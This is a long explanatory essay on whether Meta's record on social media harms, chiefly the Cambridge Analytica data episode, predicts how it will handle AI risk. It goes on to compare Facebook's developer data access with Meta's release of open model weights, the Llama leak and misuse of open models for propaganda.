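# Meta's social media harms record as evidence about its AI conduct

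## The argument from Meta's record, and the background it needs

Meta Platforms is the American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Over the past decade, regulators, journalists, state governments and some former employees have accused it of letting outsiders harvest its users' data, helping to spread hatred during the mass violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and building products that harm teenagers. Meta now also makes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many critics make the argument from the record, which is that Meta's handling of social media harms shows how it will handle AI risk.

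The argument is that Meta's leaders repeatedly had signs that a product was hurting people, but did too little or acted too late when fixing it would have meant slower growth or less money. AI will give them the same sort of choice with more at stake, the argument goes, so they will probably choose badly again. The claim about the past can be checked episode by episode. The prediction is harder to assess, because some of what people fear from AI is catastrophic risk (very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as help with weapons or loss of human control), and it isn't obvious that this is the same sort of problem as a feed that keeps a fourteen-year-old awake.

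A recent example is Yank-Jacobs (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, did not. Yank-Jacobs interprets his absence in light of the 2010s, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried publicly about runaway AI while Zuckerberg, on this account, amplified political extremism, addicted teenagers, and changed his justifications as the politics changed. Now that Meta's models are competitive, Yank-Jacobs fears its indifference will drag down rivals that would otherwise compete on safety. One weakness of this argument is that it compares two executives' public statements, which take little effort to make, with the conduct of a third executive's company.

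People who disagree about AI policy can share the distrust. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agrees with much of what Zuckerberg wants for AI and still calls him the last person to trust with delivering it. The reason is again the record: Masnick holds Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone for turning an open web into closed silos. (Meta's own position, which Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, set out in August 2026, is that safety comes from a balance of power, with advanced AI in everyone's hands.)

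### What Meta is

Facebook launched in 2004. Its parent company, Meta, now also runs Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, and about 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2025. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025 and a net profit of $60.5 billion. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion, or nearly 98% of the revenue. Its virtual reality and smart-glasses division took in $2.2 billion and lost $19.2 billion.

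Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows times the average price of an ad. In 2025 it showed 12% more ads at a 9% higher average price, so its advertising revenue grew 22%. The number of ads it can show depends on how many people open the apps, how long they stay and how densely Meta packs the ads. This is why engagement (measurable user activity such as likes, comments, shares and time spent) comes up in nearly every episode below.

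According to the investor coalition ICCR, Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the shareholder votes because he owns nearly all of the stock that carries ten votes a share.

Meta's first well-known AI models were the Llama family, which it began releasing in 2023 with open weights, meaning anyone could download, run and modify the trained parameters. Llama ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), and Meta changed course and hired a new research team. The resulting division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model in the spring of 2026.

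The product most people have encountered is Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. It is available as a free app and as a chatbot inside Meta's other apps (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Muse can search the web, make purchases, analyse a user's bank data, recommend insurance plans and go through health information. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?*, points out that it is only as useful as the sensitive data its users hand over. Meta has announced data protections for Muse.

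Two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed in October. Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks. That result raises the stakes of the argument. While Meta's models trailed the field, a careless decision about one of them added little to what anybody could already do with a competitor's. A careless decision about a model that leads on cybersecurity tasks could add more, and could harm people who have never used Instagram.

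### Four versions of the argument

Critics who say "look at their record" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

The leaders version of the argument is that the same leaders will choose the same way, and that Zuckerberg's past decisions are the best guide to his future ones. He ran the company through every episode in the timeline below, he runs it now, and the other shareholders can't outvote him. Most of Yank-Jacobs's case is of this kind, and it relies on a pair of speeches and posts. In 2018 Zuckerberg promised to take a more active part in cleaning up Facebook, but by 2019 he was warning that platforms which decide what people may say are the real threat to free expression. This reversal supports the prediction that he will do what suits the business only if both positions suited the business when he took them. Otherwise it mostly shows that he is hard to predict.

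Some of Meta's leaders have also changed. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, joined in 2025, after most of these events. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself without limits. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown the month before. He has voting control of Meta, so he could overrule Wang if they disagreed about a particular model.

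The incentives version of the argument doesn't depend on a judgment of anyone's character. A company that lives on advertising would profit from more engagement and more data whoever ran it. AI already serves that business. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that it "is accelerating our core business today". In the same results, Meta (2026) reported that second-quarter costs rose 55% from a year earlier while revenue rose 28%, so operating profit fell. That gives Meta good reason to make money from its AI products soon.

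The incentives version of the argument depends on how people will pay for Meta's AI. The more capable versions of Muse cost $20 or $100 a month, and a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, though heavy use costs Meta more in computing. If subscriptions became the main income from AI, Meta would have less incentive to hold people's attention. But the basic version is free, and Meta has a programme for using chatbot data in advertising, which the privacy group EPIC and its allies have asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, to suspend. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) applies the lesson of social media to the whole AI industry, and anyone persuaded by the incentives version should be about as wary of any other company that funds its AI with ads.

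The mechanisms version of the argument is that the technical and organisational causes of Meta's social media harms recur in AI products. These causes were settings that exposed data unless users changed them, feeds that promoted whatever drew a reaction, and too few staff who could read the local language. One test case is Muse Image, an image generator that Meta launched on 7 July 2026 with a feature that let people make AI pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account. Account holders were included by default and had to opt out, which Public Citizen criticised in *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026). Meta removed the feature three days later, as the Identity Theft Resource Center recounted in *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

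*Meta's Consent Machine*, a commentary in CIO Insights, concedes that the mechanism this time was different from those of the earlier scandals, but calls the governance failure familiar. If only a habit of launching first and asking later recurs, the leaders or the incentives explain more than the mechanism does. The mechanisms match more closely for companion chatbots. EPIC describes a Meta chatbot that drew a man with cognitive difficulties into a flirtation. The match is weakest for catastrophic risk, where there is no feed or default setting to compare.

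The last version of the argument, about penalties, is that past penalties failed to change Meta's conduct, so the threat of future ones will not restrain it either. In 2019 the FTC imposed a consent order on Facebook, a binding settlement that sets duties for future conduct, with penalties for breach. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, and EPIC's *Social Media Privacy* quotes his attack on the advertising model that, in his view, drove the abuses. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, has since accused the FTC of "a sordid history of letting Meta off the hook". This criticism applies to regulators as much as to Meta. If it is right, a better-intentioned company under the same regulators would be nearly as free to misbehave.

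Critics sometimes overstate the case against Meta. In October, Cadwalladr (2026) wrote in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* that "nothing has structurally changed" since the data scandal that her reporting helped to expose in 2018. Six weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay 47 American states $17 billion and to put hard daily time limits on children's use of Facebook and Instagram. The agreement may not work. The payment is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, or a bit over a quarter of its profit for that year. But Meta's income depends on how much people use its products, so daily limits are a structural change if Meta carries them out.

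### The main episodes by date

- January 2018: Facebook adopts meaningful social interactions (MSI), a feed metric that gives comments and reshares more weight than likes.
- March 2018: The *Observer* publishes Christopher Wylie's evidence about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data.
- March 2018: United Nations investigators link Facebook to the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.
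- 2019: The FTC imposes its new privacy order on Facebook.
- 2021: The *Wall Street Journal* reports on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook data scientist, copied.
- 2023: A coalition of American states sues Meta over its effects on young users.
- January 2025: Meta ends its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosens its moderation.
- March 2026: Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta in cases about young users.
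- April 2026: The European Commission issues preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over children under 13.
- July 2026: Meta launches Muse Image and withdraws its most disputed feature.
- August 2026: Meta settles with 47 states for $17 billion.
- September and October 2026: Meta releases the Muse agent and the Muse Wonder models.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence for these episodes is of six kinds: judges' findings, jury verdicts, settlements without admission, leaked documents, testimony and untested allegations. They cannot be ranked neatly from strongest to weakest, because a piece of evidence can be strong on one question and nearly useless on another.

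When a judge decides the facts of a case, the judge hears both sides and explains in writing which facts they accepted and why. Jurors also hear both sides, but they usually answer a list of questions on a form without giving reasons. In an American civil case, the usual standard is whether the claim is more likely true than not, so a verdict against Meta can still leave considerable doubt. Higher courts can overturn both judges' decisions and jury verdicts.

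How much weight a regulator's findings carry depends on the stage they have reached. In April 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to keep out children under 13. ICCR (2026) highlights, among other details, the findings that a child could enter a false birth date without any check and that reporting an underage user could take up to seven clicks. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, around $12 billion on the 2025 figures. Until then, the findings are accusations by an authority that has investigated, and they carry more weight than a claimant's complaint but less than a ruling.

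Settlements are the easiest part of the record to misread, because defendants commonly settle without admitting the claims. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended the following week, before the jury decided anything. Virginia's attorney general announced that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, while Meta described the settlement as building on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers. No court had ruled on which of them was right.

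The size of the payment doesn't settle the matter either. One press estimate put the possible penalty at $200 billion, and Meta mentioned as much as $1.4 trillion in a court filing, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Leaving aside the cost of the design changes, paying $17 billion to avoid a $200 billion loss makes sense if the chance of that loss is above 8.5%, so a company might pay it while expecting to win. A settlement does establish what the company agreed to do next.

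Testimony comes from a named person under oath, whom the other side can question. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in Oakland that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety when designing its products. AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026) takes its headline from evidence given that week. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, then testified in defense of Meta's record on child safety. Both men had direct knowledge of the company and reasons to see it as they did. Because of the settlement, no jury weighed their accounts against each other.

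An allegation, the weakest grade, is a claim that its author has yet to prove. The states' claim that Meta deliberately designed features to addict children was an allegation in 2023 and was still one when the trial ended. If a complaint quotes real internal emails, those emails count as documents, though lawyers picked them to help win the case.

The remaining evidence is leaked documents, which show different things from verdicts. Suppose a slide from an internal presentation reports that a product makes some teenagers feel worse. If the slide is genuine, it is very good evidence that somebody at the company believed this, or at least had data pointing that way, on a certain date. It is not good evidence that the belief was true, since the research behind it may be a small survey, and it doesn't show that Zuckerberg saw it. A verdict shows that jurors who heard Meta's answer decided that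 the legal test for harm or deception was met, but they may never have been asked who knew what, and when. A slide with proof that it reached an executive can therefore support the leaders version more strongly than a large award of damages does, though it adds hardly anything to the penalties version.

Leaks also reflect the choices of the people who leak and publish them. Haugen chose thousands of documents to photograph and passed them to Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, which then decided what to print. Retellings involve further choices. *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's 2026 film about her, intertwines her disclosures with the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, though by Haugen's account she came forward about nine months after it.

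## How Facebook's developer platform exposed user data to Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data in 2014 and 2015, so this is some of the oldest conduct in the record. The main facts aren't in dispute. For about five years, an outside developer could collect information about people who had never used the developer's app if one of their Facebook friends had. A psychologist used this access to build personality profiles of tens of millions of Americans, which he sold to Cambridge Analytica. There is strong evidence that Facebook lost control of its users' data, but only very weak evidence that the data swung an election.

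Much of the detail comes from complaints that US agencies filed against Facebook in July 2019. Facebook settled, so no court tested the allegations, though the agencies quoted many internal documents.

### How one person's consent released other people's data

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007, so that they could build games, quizzes and music services that ran inside Facebook. In April 2010 it launched the first version of the Graph API. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program can use to request data from another. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes how an app used this one:

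1. A user started to install an app, and a screen listed the kinds of data that the app wanted.
2. The user agreed.
3. Facebook sent the app the data about that user. It also sent what the app had requested about the user's friends, which could include their birthdays, photos, check-ins, relationships, work history and the pages they had liked.

Apps could collect data about a user's friends without asking them. The friends could block this in advance, but by default the sharing covered nearly everything except their religious and political views and whom they were interested in dating. The control was on a settings page about apps, where people who never used apps had no reason to look, and very few users changed it. Someone who had limited their posts to friends could easily believe that only friends would see them. Facebook's main privacy page carried a warning that friends could pass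 information on to apps, but Facebook removed it in late 2012, about four months after an FTC order over this same practice took effect.

In Facebook's favour, its data policy explained that friends' apps could receive a person's information, and new users had to accept terms that referred to the policy. But the terms and the policy together ran to about 13,600 words. In 2023 a Canadian judge ruled that the country's privacy commissioner had not proved a lack of meaningful consent. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision the next year. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc*, Rennie (2024) found for all three judges that Facebook had neither obtained meaningful consent nor adequately safeguarded the data. That finding carries more weight than the American allegations, but it could still be overturned. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026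 and reserved judgment, according to CIPPIC (2026), a law clinic that appeared in the case.

Facebook had ordinary business reasons to share friends' data. Apps gave people more to do on Facebook, and some apps couldn't work without the data. A birthday calendar, for example, needs friends' birthdays. By 2013 the platform offered 41 million apps. Rennie explained that the more advertisers knew about Facebook's users, the more Facebook earned from advertising.

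Developers also bought advertising. The US Department of Justice alleged that in 2013 Facebook considered basing their access to data on how much they spent. It would have asked developers whose apps spent more than $250,000 on mobile ads to confirm that the apps needed the data, and cut off access for apps that spent less. This is the episode's best support for the incentives version of the argument from the record, because it suggests that staff weighed advertising money directly against access to people's data.

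To get access, a developer ticked a box agreeing to Facebook's rules, which banned the sale of user data. Software checked that the app's link to a privacy policy worked, but Facebook admitted in the Canadian case that it didn't verify what the policies contained. Facebook took about 6 million enforcement actions against apps between August 2012 and July 2018, although the reasons for them are unknown. A bigger weakness was that once a developer had copied the data to its own servers, Facebook had no technical means of tracking it or taking it back. AI developers have the same problem with a model once they have released its weights.

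### How long Facebook took to close the access

Facebook's staff had spotted the problem with apps' access to friends' data before the app at the centre of the scandal existed. By August 2013, according to the US Department of Justice, the company had decided to end that access. It explained in an internal document that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the next month of 30 days of activity found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee was surprised to learn that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

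Facebook announced the change at its developer conference in April 2014. From then on, new apps had to use a second version of the Graph API, which withheld friends' data. Existing apps kept the old access until 30 April 2015, and the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook didn't tell users about the extra year.

A notice period is normal when a change will break other companies' software, but here the delay made the scandal possible. The developer launched his app about three months after Facebook had decided to close the access, and he gathered most of his data after Facebook had announced the closure. Facebook had noticed the risk, which the FTC had also complained about, and chose a fix that would have worked, but took 20 months to apply it. The episode is therefore a poor example of a company failing to notice a risk.

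Even after the April 2015 closure, more than two dozen developers privately kept access to friends' data, some for months and others for years. They included game, retail and technology companies and makers of dating apps. The last arrangements ended in June 2018 according to the Department of Justice, or in March according to Rennie. A few of these developers had received the access as part of a test that Facebook then left running, which looks like carelessness. The private exceptions that Facebook granted on purpose are harder to excuse, because it had publicly announced that this kind of access was over.

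### Kogan's quiz

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app in November 2013 for his own research. Other researchers at the university had found that they could predict Facebook users' personalities from the public pages those users had liked. Cambridge Analytica wanted to target political advertising at voters based on their personalities, and it approached Kogan in January 2014. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), he appealed to the company partly because he already had an app. His app could collect data from its users' friends for another year, while a new app would have come under the stricter rules immediately.

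In May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook for extended access to user data, and Facebook refused. Rennie pointed out that the request didn't prompt Facebook to look into how Kogan's app was using the access it already had. A month later Kogan's new company signed a contract with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica to profile voters in 11 American states.

A survey firm recruited Facebook users over the summer and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and authorise the app, later known as "thisisyourdigitallife". Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. Kogan and his partners then added a promise that the app would not download their names or other identifying information. This was false, because the app collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. The FTC's case rests on this deception. Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's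 chief executive, settled, and the FTC later reported that the bankrupt company never answered the complaint.

The survey answers gave Kogan a personality score for each participant. He used these scores to train an algorithm that predicted personality from page likes alone, then ran it on the participants' friends, who had not taken the survey. He matched the friends to voter records by details such as name, date of birth and location, and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica.

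The SEC (2019), the American stock market regulator, described the sale of the data in its own complaint against Facebook. Under a second agreement, in January 2015, Cambridge Analytica paid Kogan's company £200,000 for the names, birthdays, locations, personality scores and some page likes of about 30 million users across all 50 states. Kogan had finished transferring the data by the end of May. He also passed data to the company of Christopher Wylie, who in 2018 became the *Observer*'s main source for the story.

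About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook (2018) estimated that it had reached the information of up to 87 million, which is about 322 people per install:

270,000 installs × 322 people per install ≈ 87 million people

The multiplier is roughly the number of friends each participant had, minus those already counted on another participant's list. Facebook's estimate is an upper bound. Zuckerberg explained in a press call that the company had no logs going back that far, so it took the longest friends list each participant could have had and assumed Kogan had collected all of it (Fortune, 2018). The FTC's figures were lower, at 50 to 65 million friends from 250,000 to 270,000 American installs, or about 185 to 260 friends per install.

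In Canada, 272 people installed the quiz app, but it exposed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians. That is over 2,200 for each installer, far more friends than most people have, so most of the exposed Canadians must have been friends of participants in other countries.

The app may have collected data on 87 million people, and the documented transfer to Cambridge Analytica covered about 30 million of them. The whole project cost the firm over $500,000, or roughly two cents for each of those 30 million.

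### What Facebook did when it found out

On 11 December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Kogan had taken data from tens of millions of Facebook users to build profiles for Cambridge Analytica. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day, according to the SEC, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had handed over personality scores. Facebook removed the app and told both to delete the data they had.

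Facebook then relied on Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to confirm that they had deleted the data. Kogan certified deletion in June 2016. He also disclosed that, besides scores, he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and page likes, which neither he nor the firm had mentioned the previous December. Cambridge Analytica didn't certify deletion until April 2017. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) found that the firm had made real attempts to delete the data in 2016 and 2017, but that its staff were unsure how well these had worked. According to the FTC, some individuals or organisations still held the data, or models built from it, in 2019.

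Facebook didn't tell the affected users, and it didn't suspend Kogan or Cambridge Analytica until 2018. The SEC alleged that more than 30 Facebook employees had learned of the transfer, including senior managers in its legal, policy and communications groups. In March 2017, Facebook's press staff nevertheless told reporters that the investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". In its reports to investors, Facebook continued to describe the misuse of data by developers as something that might happen.

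The SEC blamed the misleading reports on poor procedures. Facebook had no system for telling the people who wrote the reports about such incidents. The SEC didn't allege that Zuckerberg knew about the transfer. The complaint therefore supports the version of the argument about leaders less than its account of what junior and senior staff knew might suggest.

In March 2018, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* told Facebook what they were about to publish. Facebook announced the news first, in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), which disclosed what the company had learned in 2015. Grewal, a Facebook lawyer, added the next day that it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, because everyone involved had consented. He was right that nobody had broken into Facebook's systems or stolen a password. But the friends of people who used Kogan's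 app had not consented to it. At most, they had left a setting unchanged. The episode is also more informative about Facebook than a hack would be, because the system worked as designed, and even careful companies sometimes get hacked.

Facebook's share price fell 14% within a week. KQED's *Facebook Says Cambridge Analytica Data Grab May Be Much Bigger* reports that in April Zuckerberg said Facebook hadn't done enough to prevent abuse and called this his own mistake. The company also began to investigate other apps. In 2014, more than 13,000 apps had been requesting friends' data every day, and the US Department of Justice alleged that Facebook could not establish where most of the data had gone. Kogan's case became public, but nobody knows how many others there were.

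### Whether the data changed any votes

The data could have affected an election only if Cambridge Analytica used it in a campaign, its predictions were good enough to pick out the right people, and the advertisements changed what those people did.

It is fairly clear that the firm used the data for some political work. The SEC alleged that the firm used Kogan's scores to target advertisements for its clients. In late 2016, some of Facebook's advertising staff knew that the firm, whose clients included a political action committee, was naming their advertising audiences after personality traits. The ICO suspected that the data had played a part in that year's presidential election but could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign.

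It did rule out the data's use in the British referendum on leaving the EU, because the data Kogan had shared was about American voters. Cambridge Analytica appeared to have done a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, using a political party's membership data.

The predictions were probably not very good. The ICO reviewed 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents to reconstruct what the firm had done, and found mostly standard methods and free software. Staff had tried various machine learning models from public code libraries and kept the ones that predicted best. These models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were likely much less accurate for anyone else, which would include nearly all of the 30 million.

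Some of Cambridge Analytica's own staff doubted its results and worried about what their bosses were claiming in public. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. These doubts make the firm's sales pitch weak evidence of its power, though some critics rely on it.

The ICO was investigating possible breaches of data protection law and was not set up to determine whether the advertisements changed anyone's behaviour. That would take something like a comparison between voters who saw the advertisements and similar voters who didn't. In 2018 the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote that "we may never know" whether people had been influenced without realising it, a passage reproduced in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

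Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), by a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned Denham, disputes that the 2020 letter cleared the firm. It argues that the letter was narrow and left out newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The objection is partly fair, because several senior figures had refused to be interviewed and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. Ordinary targeted advertising may also have had some effect, including on whether people voted. But gaps in the investigation aren't evidence that the firm influenced voters, and the ICO's findings are strong evidence against the popular story that it had a secret psychological weapon.

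Critics of Meta's AI plans can drop the electoral claim without weakening their case much, because Facebook's failure to control its users' data would be just as serious if none of Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had worked.

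## Open data access compared with open model weights

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers. Customers send requests and get answers back, and the company can log the traffic, refuse a request or suspend an account. A company that releases the weights gives up those controls, because the model then runs on other people's machines.

Releasing open model weights appears similar to opening Facebook's developer platform. In both cases Meta gave outsiders something powerful, relied on terms of use to prevent abuse, gained from what the outsiders built, and knew little about what they did afterwards. If the parallel holds, the mechanisms version of the argument from the record would also apply to catastrophic risk, where it is otherwise weakest.

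### What Meta gives away and what it gets back

Facebook gave developers data about people, while a weight release gives them a model that can write text or code and carry out tasks. Both kinds of access attract developers. Muse Spark Open, a large model whose weights Meta released in October 2026, was available through seven companies' paid services on its first day. Developers can also change the model, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free tools for training it further.

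Open model weights bring Meta income less directly than Facebook's platform did, but the company still expects to gain. By 2023, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to Meta's commercial success. Platformer points out that several of the policies Zuckerberg asked for in his August 2026 essay would help Meta's business. For example, export controls on advanced chips would favour its open models over Chinese ones.

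As on Facebook's platform, the main restraint on outsiders is a legal agreement, in this case Meta's licence, which people accept when they download Muse Spark Open. Meta can enforce the licence against a business with an address and assets, but it can do little to enforce it against an anonymous fraudster or a foreign intelligence service.

### The leak of the first Llama

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model only to researchers who applied and got its approval. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that has no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traces the leak to a user of the message board 4chan, who posted the download links. Somebody then proposed adding the links to Llama's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to mock the application process.

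The Llama leak is the closest parallel to Cambridge Analytica. Aleksandr Kogan was a researcher with permission to use the data Meta gave him, and he passed it on. Whoever leaked Llama presumably had permission to use the model too, or got the files from someone who did. A single leak was enough to make the model public, however many applicants Meta had vetted properly.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and that it seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it was tracking what people did with the model. In 2014, regulators could have asked Facebook much the same questions about app developers. The senators also mentioned that Meta was under an FTC consent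 order, but they didn't develop the comparison.

Their letter makes an accusation based partly on how little Meta had published about its testing. Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI". Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI.

Once Meta had seen that it couldn't keep a model within a group of approved researchers, it had to choose between keeping the weights to itself and accepting that anyone might get them. It let the general public download later Llama models rather than tightening access. A critic could call this a refusal to learn from the leak, but Meta announced the policy openly, whereas many Facebook users had no idea that their friends' apps could collect their data.

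### Detecting misuse and withdrawing access

One case illustrates how hard misuse is to see. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the cybersecurity firm Recorded Future, describes a covert Russian influence network that created at least 300 websites between January and September 2025. Many posed as local news outlets, and others as political parties or fact-checkers. The firm identified two altered versions of a small Llama 3 model that the network was likely using to write articles. Both were "uncensored", meaning somebody had removed the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. The network ran its models on its own infrastructure, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund.

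If CopyCop had used a closed model, its requests would have gone through the servers of a company that could have noticed the pattern and banned the account. A copy of Llama running on the network's own machines sends Meta nothing. Facebook had more oversight of its app developers, because it could count each app's requests for data and lost track of the data only after developers had copied it. A company that releases weights cannot see how the model is used once someone has downloaded it.

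Some monitoring is still possible. Many developers rent an open model from a hosting company because they lack the hardware to run it, and the company can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Outside investigators can also infer misuse from its results, as Recorded Future did. That method suits propaganda, which has to be public to have any effect, but it would be bad at detecting someone who privately asked a model for help with a weapon.

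Withdrawing access is even harder. Facebook closed its API to most developers in 2015, which stopped new copying but did not remove existing copies. Meta could likewise remove Muse Spark Open from its official download pages, but the software company Unsloth has already posted a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Meta could ask Hugging Face to take that down too, but copies on private computers would remain. Facebook at least knew who Kogan was and could demand that he certify deletion, although the value of that certification was doubtful. After the Llama leak, Meta had no list of the people who held the files.

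Time affects copied personal data and copied model weights differently. A person's date of birth never changes, so a stolen record of it remains useful. A model loses much of its importance as better ones appear, and few people would now worry about someone having the first Llama. But outsiders can make a downloaded model more dangerous than it was at release by training it further or removing its refusals. A company testing a model before release therefore has to consider what other people could turn it into.

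### Consent and the people harmed

Kogan's app took information that, in the ordinary sense, belonged to the friends of the people who installed it. Facebook sent it to him without their meaningful consent, which would have wronged them even if he had never sold it. Model weights are Meta's own product, and giving someone a copy doesn't in itself invade anyone's privacy. The harm comes later, if someone uses the model to defraud or deceive people.

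People harmed with an open model haven't consented either. They may never have used a Meta product, and no equivalent of a privacy setting could protect them. But the same is true of people harmed with a closed model or many other general-purpose tools. People harmed with Meta's open models can reasonably ask it to take care over foreseeable misuse, which is a different duty from getting permission before sharing someone's data.

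Training the models does raise questions of consent. U.S. senators asked in their letter whether Meta had trained Llama on its users' posts. Meta had implicitly denied this in its research paper by ruling out proprietary data. Writers and artists are also suing over the use of their work in training. These complaints apply whether or not Meta releases the weights, so they do little to support the comparison with Facebook's platform.

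### What outsiders can do with the weights besides misuse them

The release of data about the friends of Kogan's participants did nothing to protect those friends from its misuse. Open weights give the public some protection along with the risk, because researchers can study a model's internal workings, test it without the company's permission and publish what they find. Blumenthal and Hawley conceded in their letter that full access allows some safety research that is harder to do on closed systems.

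According to TIME's summary, Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer against accidental harm because more people could inspect them, as has happened with open-source software. He expected governments and large companies to counter deliberate misuse by using their own AI to police less sophisticated actors.

The software comparison is only partly right. When an outsider finds a flaw in a program, its developers can issue a fix, and most users will install it. If the flaw is that a model will help with fraud, the developer can fix the next version, but a fraudster has no reason to switch. Inspection therefore does more to protect honest users from a model's mistakes than to protect the public from misuse.

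Whether Zuckerberg's point about policing holds depends on the kind of attack. Better AI can help a bank catch scam messages or a software company repair its code before someone breaks in. Biological weapons are much harder to defend against, because detecting an attack quickly doesn't undo it. Zuckerberg also assumed that everyone would have similar generations of models. A defender with only an older open model could be outmatched by an attacker with a newer model.

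### How much a release adds

Even a model that people misuse may not have made the world more dangerous, because they might have done the same thing without it. What matters is the difference between two situations:

added harm = harm if Meta releases the model − harm if it doesn't

The second term depends on what else people could use, and for Facebook's data it was small. Kogan could get voter records elsewhere, but he had no other source for the page likes of tens of millions of people. That makes it easy to blame Facebook for the loss of privacy.

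Llama probably made CopyCop cheaper to run or harder to shut down, without giving it an ability it would otherwise have lacked. Other developers, including Mistral in France and Alibaba in China, had released small open models by then. Recorded Future, which had documented the network in 2024, counted the network's use of open models among "marginal improvements" to its methods. Of the 35 sites aimed at American readers that the firm found in April 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or drawn any mention on social media. The case is good evidence that Meta can't control who uses its models, but it does little to show that releasing Llama 3 did much damage.

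An example in the senators' letter has the same weakness. The senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note that pretends to be from someone's son and asks for money, while Llama would write it. But a fraudster can write that note unaided in a couple of minutes. A model could still add a good deal of harm by letting one person send thousands of convincing notes in languages they don't speak, and a single example can't measure that.

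Critics and Meta should both be careful with this reasoning. If every company justifies its release by pointing to the others, they can all move towards more dangerous models without any of them appearing to add much risk. The argument also fails for a company whose model is more capable than any other available for download.

### Which of Meta's current models are open

By late October 2026 Meta had opened the weights of two models in its Muse family and kept its strongest one closed.

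| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed |

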